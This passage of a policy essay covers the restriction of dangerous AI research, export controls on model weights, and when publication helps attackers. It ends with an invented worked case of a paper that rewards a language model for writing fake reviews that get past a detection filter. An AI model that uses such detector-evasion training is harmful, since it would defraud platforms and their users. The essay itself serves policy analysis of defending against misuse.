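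For research itself, Mark and Scher suggest the Atomic Energy Act, with its "born secret" rule, as a model. An AI version would need a new law, because courts now expect Congress to authorise major policies clearly. The agency in charge could employ specialists to decide individual cases, though its procedures might be too slow for the field. Restricted nuclear information is also much easier to recognise than its AI equivalent would be, yet Scher and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the Constitution allows the nuclear rule to be used against private citizens. Aaron Scher worked on both the treaty and the legal paper, so these doubts come from someone who wants restrictions to succeed. Signing the treaty would not remove the doubts, because the United States would still have to enforce it under its own constitution.

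### For and against a rule

The best argument for restricting research is that limits on chips will not stay effective otherwise. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could come with little warning. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to prevent superintelligence.

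A ban could also work without catching everyone. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable systems, and most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. He guesses that a ban would reduce effort on such research to 1–10% of its present level. He calls the figure speculative, but even a much smaller reduction would slow progress.

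Even people who do not fear superintelligence have some reason to support a written rule. Officials already influence research through unpublished thresholds and, reportedly, private requests to pause work. Researchers can read a public rule, argue about it and challenge it in court.

Opponents can reply that the work would move abroad. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. *Restricting dangerous research* notes that Soviet scientists kept combining DNA while biologists elsewhere observed the 1974 pause. The Soviet Union also signed the treaty against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran a secret programme for two decades with tens of thousands of staff,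 far more than a secret AI project might need to start.

Researchers could also stay where they are and describe their work differently. Article VIII exempts particular applications, so a team with a general training method would have an incentive to call it a project on medical images. Inspectors might recognise the method in a large training run, but an official reading the proposal probably would not.

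Enforcement could do harm as well. Scher's list includes lie detectors, monitoring software on researchers' computers and sting operations, and he warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A vague definition makes this more likely, because officials can stretch it to cover people they dislike. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10% may accept that danger and the loss of useful research, but both are far too much to accept for someone mainly worried about fraud and hacking.

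The three questions are too loose to support a ban in either case. A safer rule would use them to decide which papers an expert should read, and leave any restriction to a narrower legal standard. In the United States, even a short compulsory delay could count as a prior restraint. The safest version is therefore probably a voluntary system like the one academics and officials recommended for cryptography papers in 1981, with published criteria and a deadline for the government's reply.

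## What can an official do once a method is public?

Most papers are already online when an official receives them. Readers in many countries may have copies, and no government can get those back. An official can still influence who builds on the paper, how quickly they do it, and how well prepared the likely victims are.

### The exemption for published information

American export rules do not apply to most published research. As worded in August 2026, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, treats unclassified technology or software as "published", and so outside the rules, once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or presenting it at a conference open to any interested person is enough.

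The exemption also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that researchers send to co-authors, editors or reviewers in any country, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. An export officer therefore cannot normally use these rules to stop a paper during peer review. *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists further exemptions for the results of fundamental research (roughly, research that scientists expect to publish), for university courses and for published patents.

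Two kinds of published material can stay under the Commerce Department's rules. One is encryption software, unless it meets certain conditions, and the other is any file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm. Under the firearm exception, the department can control a ready-to-use file without restricting the knowledge behind it. It could try to write a similar exception for model weights.

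With a machine-learning paper, the material its authors kept back usually matters most. Publishing the paper does not publish their private code. If they later send that code to a foreign company, or help its engineers get the method working, they may be exporting technology that the exemption does not cover. They need a licence only if another part of the rules requires one. Private weights are also unpublished until their owner posts them for anyone to download.

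### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give officials a way to work out who gains from a paper. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the result from one another or discovered it themselves, as a spy agency with excellent mathematicians might. They also gain little if they cannot understand the result or lack the other things they need to use it, which is probably true of a petty thief. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who can use a result but could not have discovered it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

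Who a published method helps depends on what the researchers release. A new idea helps capable teams that would not have thought of it, and code and weights also help people with less skill or money. So if the researchers have released only a paper, the least skilled attackers have probably gained little so far.

An official assessing one paper should count the substitutes for its method that already exist, because the official cannot assume that everyone else will hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe give different advice to researchers, who often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it. They advise researchers to ignore that argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for a conference setting its policy, since otherwise every group could use the same argument to justify publishing.

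Defenders gain from a paper if it tells them something new, it prompts more people to work on the problem, and an effective defence can reach the people at risk in time. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch, or repair, within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Publishing a software flaw therefore often helps defenders, at least if the software's maker has had time to prepare the patch.

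Nobody can patch human judgement the way they patch software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that is hard to give up. A company can require a second check before it sends money, but every other company, bank and family would have to change its habits too.

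Some technical weaknesses are almost as hard to remove. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

Attackers can train their systems to evade the detection software that people often propose as a defence against AI-generated fakes. In one experiment, researchers used a detector to filter articles by Grover, a program that writes fake news for research. The articles that got through were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Even an accurate detector may be impractical. For example, catching fake voices on the telephone could mean monitoring everyone's calls and wrongly flagging some genuine calls.

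Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will on balance harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of open research, which may outweigh the harm.

### The argument after this year's attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that this autumn's AI-assisted attacks mostly exploited familiar weaknesses in computer systems, which Shevlane and Dafoe considered the easiest kind to defend. Many organisations had not adopted the existing defences. Shevlane and Dafoe list slow adoption as a problem, but they expected it to matter much less for software than for locks or social habits. Slow adoption matters more now because attackers can search many networks quickly and cheaply.

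AI has probably also moved the Goldilocks zone. In 2020, someone who wanted to use a paper without its code had to be able to program the method. Coding agents can now do much of that work, so withholding code should delay fewer people, and for less time. This autumn's RSA records are some evidence of this, although experts directed the agents. The most capable groups may also depend less on one another's papers, since Anthropic and OpenAI independently found weaknesses in encryption.

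Defenders can use the same tools, and can sometimes get them first. On June 26, two weeks after restricting Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. They included American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A company can give defenders this head start only while it still controls the weights.

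The attacks are weak evidence about human judgement because the reports mainly covered break-ins to computers. The reports contain no evidence that an employee who trusts a familiar voice has become easier to protect since 2020.

### Choosing a response

Asking an expert is the easiest response. The official needs only a doubt that could change what they do next, not evidence of danger. They should know who the expert is and whether the expert works for a rival of the paper's authors. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings AI companies together with researchers and charities, suggests keeping a pool of advisers who have signed confidentiality agreements. The pool would include computer-security specialists, social scientists and people from communities that a technology might harm. An office that sets up such a pool in advance can get an answer in a day.

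The official can also ask the authors to hold back code or weights. This is worth doing only if the material is still unreleased and outsiders would need a while to rebuild it. Partnership on AI lists several arrangements, such as setting a release date, publishing weaker versions first, or sharing the work only with people who apply. A fixed date is probably the easiest to agree on, because the authors know when the wait will end. The official should say in writing that the request is voluntary, since a letter from a licensing office may not seem voluntary.

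A warning is useful if someone can act on it. For a software flaw, that is normally the software's maker. Partnership on AI points out that it is unclear whom to notify about realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human vision. The official can then look for organisations whose processes the fake would exploit, such as banks that approve payments by telephone. The warning should suggest a precaution, such as ringing customers back on a number already on file.

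Funding a defence makes sense if experts think one is possible but the people who could build it have no reason to pay for it themselves. Large technology companies often have both the staff and the motive to protect their own platforms, so public money may do more for hospitals and small firms. Before paying for a detector, the official should ask to have it tested against an attacker who has a copy.

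To justify controlling a scarce input, an official needs evidence that the method cannot work without it and that attackers have few other sources. A rule on AI chips that took effect on November 19 shows how to check the scale involved. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop people from getting around existing limits on access to American chips by using the chips remotely.

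Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips would do 10^22 FLOP in about nine hours and 10^24 FLOP in five and a half weeks. The rule could slow a Chinese company that wants to train a leading model, but it would not hinder someone repeating a $21,000 training run.

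If harm is plausible but unproven, the official can watch for misuse. This requires a visible sign, such as a distinctive piece of code in malicious software or a rise in one type of fraud complaint, and somebody in a position to notice it. The file should name that person and give a date for the next check.

### Export controls and open weights

The Biden administration created an export control for model weights in January 2025. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight ones. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the exclusion, which used section 734.7's definition of "published", and argues that such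 exemptions made the control largely symbolic.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the administration stopped enforcing the rule but left it in the regulations. This November's chip rule formally removed the control on weights.

The Commerce Department could still act against a particular company, as it did with Anthropic in June. The department's letter took effect quickly because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. One customer, which has employees in Canada, sued. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported the end of the restrictions on June 30, 18 days after they began.

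No company could have switched off an open-weight model in the same way. Lawfare reports that the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, the day after the letter. Z.ai must have trained it before then, and it may not have been able to do everything the restricted models could. But customers who had lost Anthropic's models could download it and run it on their own hardware.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". Plausible chokepoints include chips and unreleased weights. Controlling either would not reach copies that people already have, and an export rule is a poor tool against Americans who misuse a model within the United States.

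Foreign developers may keep releasing models whatever the US government does. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give weights away to sell the products around them and make users dependent. That gives the companies a commercial reason to continue.

Critics of export controls on open models disagree about what to do instead. Just Security published an argument that such controls would not fully contain the models and could harm innovation, and that it would be better to assess each model's risks and release it accordingly. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also opposes a ban, but would require developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This requirement could work for American developers before they release a model, but would be much harder to enforce against a foreign laboratory.

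*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any system for licensing model weights, because it is unsettled whether the law treats weights as speech.

### How a flag can advertise the danger

Soviet physicists noticed when papers on fission disappeared from American journals, and a public list of dangerous papers would be much easier to interpret than that disappearance. Even a private inquiry can give information away. Partnership on AI notes that it is hard to find the people who could defend against a harmful technology without announcing that the technology exists.

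The risk of flagging a paper depends partly on what attackers lack. A flag may give an idea to attackers who are short of them, but knowing which paper worries the government is less helpful to attackers who already have plenty of ideas and lack money, skill or materials.

An official's private letter can quickly become public. Commerce wrote privately to Anthropic in June, but Bloomberg published the letter four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Attackers could learn from the press coverage that a way around the models' safeguards existed, though not how it worked. The damage was limited because Anthropic had already switched the models off.

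An office can make its inquiries less revealing by making them routine. If it sends the same questions about code, weights and limitations to 20 research teams a month, mostly about harmless papers, outsiders learn very little from any one letter. The office can ask an expert about a type of attack before deciding whether to mention the paper. It can tell a bank which payment check to add without describing the method that made the check necessary. Partnership on AI raises the possibility of having authors discuss risks in an unpublished document that accompanies their paper, and an office could keep its own assessment private too.

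If the office keeps a flag secret, authors cannot dispute it, so mistakes are harder to correct. The office should therefore tell them privately and let them reply. It can publish its reasons later, once a defence is in place or the office has withdrawn the flag.

### A worked decision

Suppose a university team posts a paper about fake hotel reviews. The team trained a public language model with 7 billion parameters to write reviews, rewarding it each time a filter like those used by travel websites classified one as real. The filter had caught 90% of fakes written by older programs but only 30% of the new ones. Training took five hours on eight H100 chips. The team has not released its code or the new weights. The paper and all the figures in this example are invented.

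The official's first reading takes half an hour. Running the method takes forty chip-hours at $3 each, a total of $120, which almost anyone could afford. The experiments were on written reviews, so the method works on language. A business that sells fake praise could use it. With the method, 700 of every 1,000 fake reviews would get past the filter, up from 100. A quick search finds no copy of the code and no free tool that does nearly as well.

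The official then calls a fraud investigator to find out whether the filter is what stops the sellers. Of the five largest travel websites, three accept reviews only from guests who have paid for a stay. A seller would have to book a room for every fake review, so better writing hardly helps. The other two accept reviews from anyone and rely on the filter.

Next, the official shows the paper to a machine-learning expert from the office's list and asks how long an attacker would need to rebuild the method and how long the websites would need to respond. The expert thinks a competent programmer with a coding agent could rebuild it in about three weeks. The websites could retrain their filters in one week if they had 5,000 sample reviews. The new filters would probably catch 80% of the fake reviews. They would also wrongly reject 3% of real reviews instead of 1%, which is another 1,000 a week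 on a website that receives 50,000 real reviews a week.

Since the defenders can be ready before most attackers, the official asks the authors to wait 30 days before releasing the code or weights, and to send sample reviews privately to the two exposed websites. The official also tells the websites how many real reviews they may lose, so they can decide whether to retrain the filter or ask for proof of a stay. The official makes no public announcement. Export rules would not help because the paper is already public, and chip controls would not stop a $120 training run.

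Different answers would have led to different actions:

| What the official might have learned | What the official would do |
|---|---|
| The code and weights are already online | Skip the request for a delay and warn the two websites the same day |
| All five websites accept reviews only from paying guests | Take no action, because the filter is not the main obstacle |
| A free tool already gets 650 of 1,000 fakes past the filter | Leave the authors alone, but tell the websites that their filter is weak |
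| Retrained filters still miss most of the fakes | Advise the websites to require proof of a stay, and consider funding research on better filters |
| An attacker could rebuild the method in a day | Skip the request for a delay and help the websites prepare |
| Training costs $20 million | Check whether any likely attacker could pay, and set a date to look at the cost again |

If the authors refuse to wait, the official cannot force them to, but should still warn the websites. Otherwise, the official checks after three weeks whether the websites have acted, which leaves time to ask the authors for a short extension.

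The official also records a 20% chance that, within 90 days, investigators will find someone selling reviews made with the method, and asks the fraud investigator to look for such sellers. By then, sellers may have trained their own models to get past the new filters. If the share of fakes getting through has risen again, the websites would probably do better to require proof of a stay than to retrain their filters a second time.
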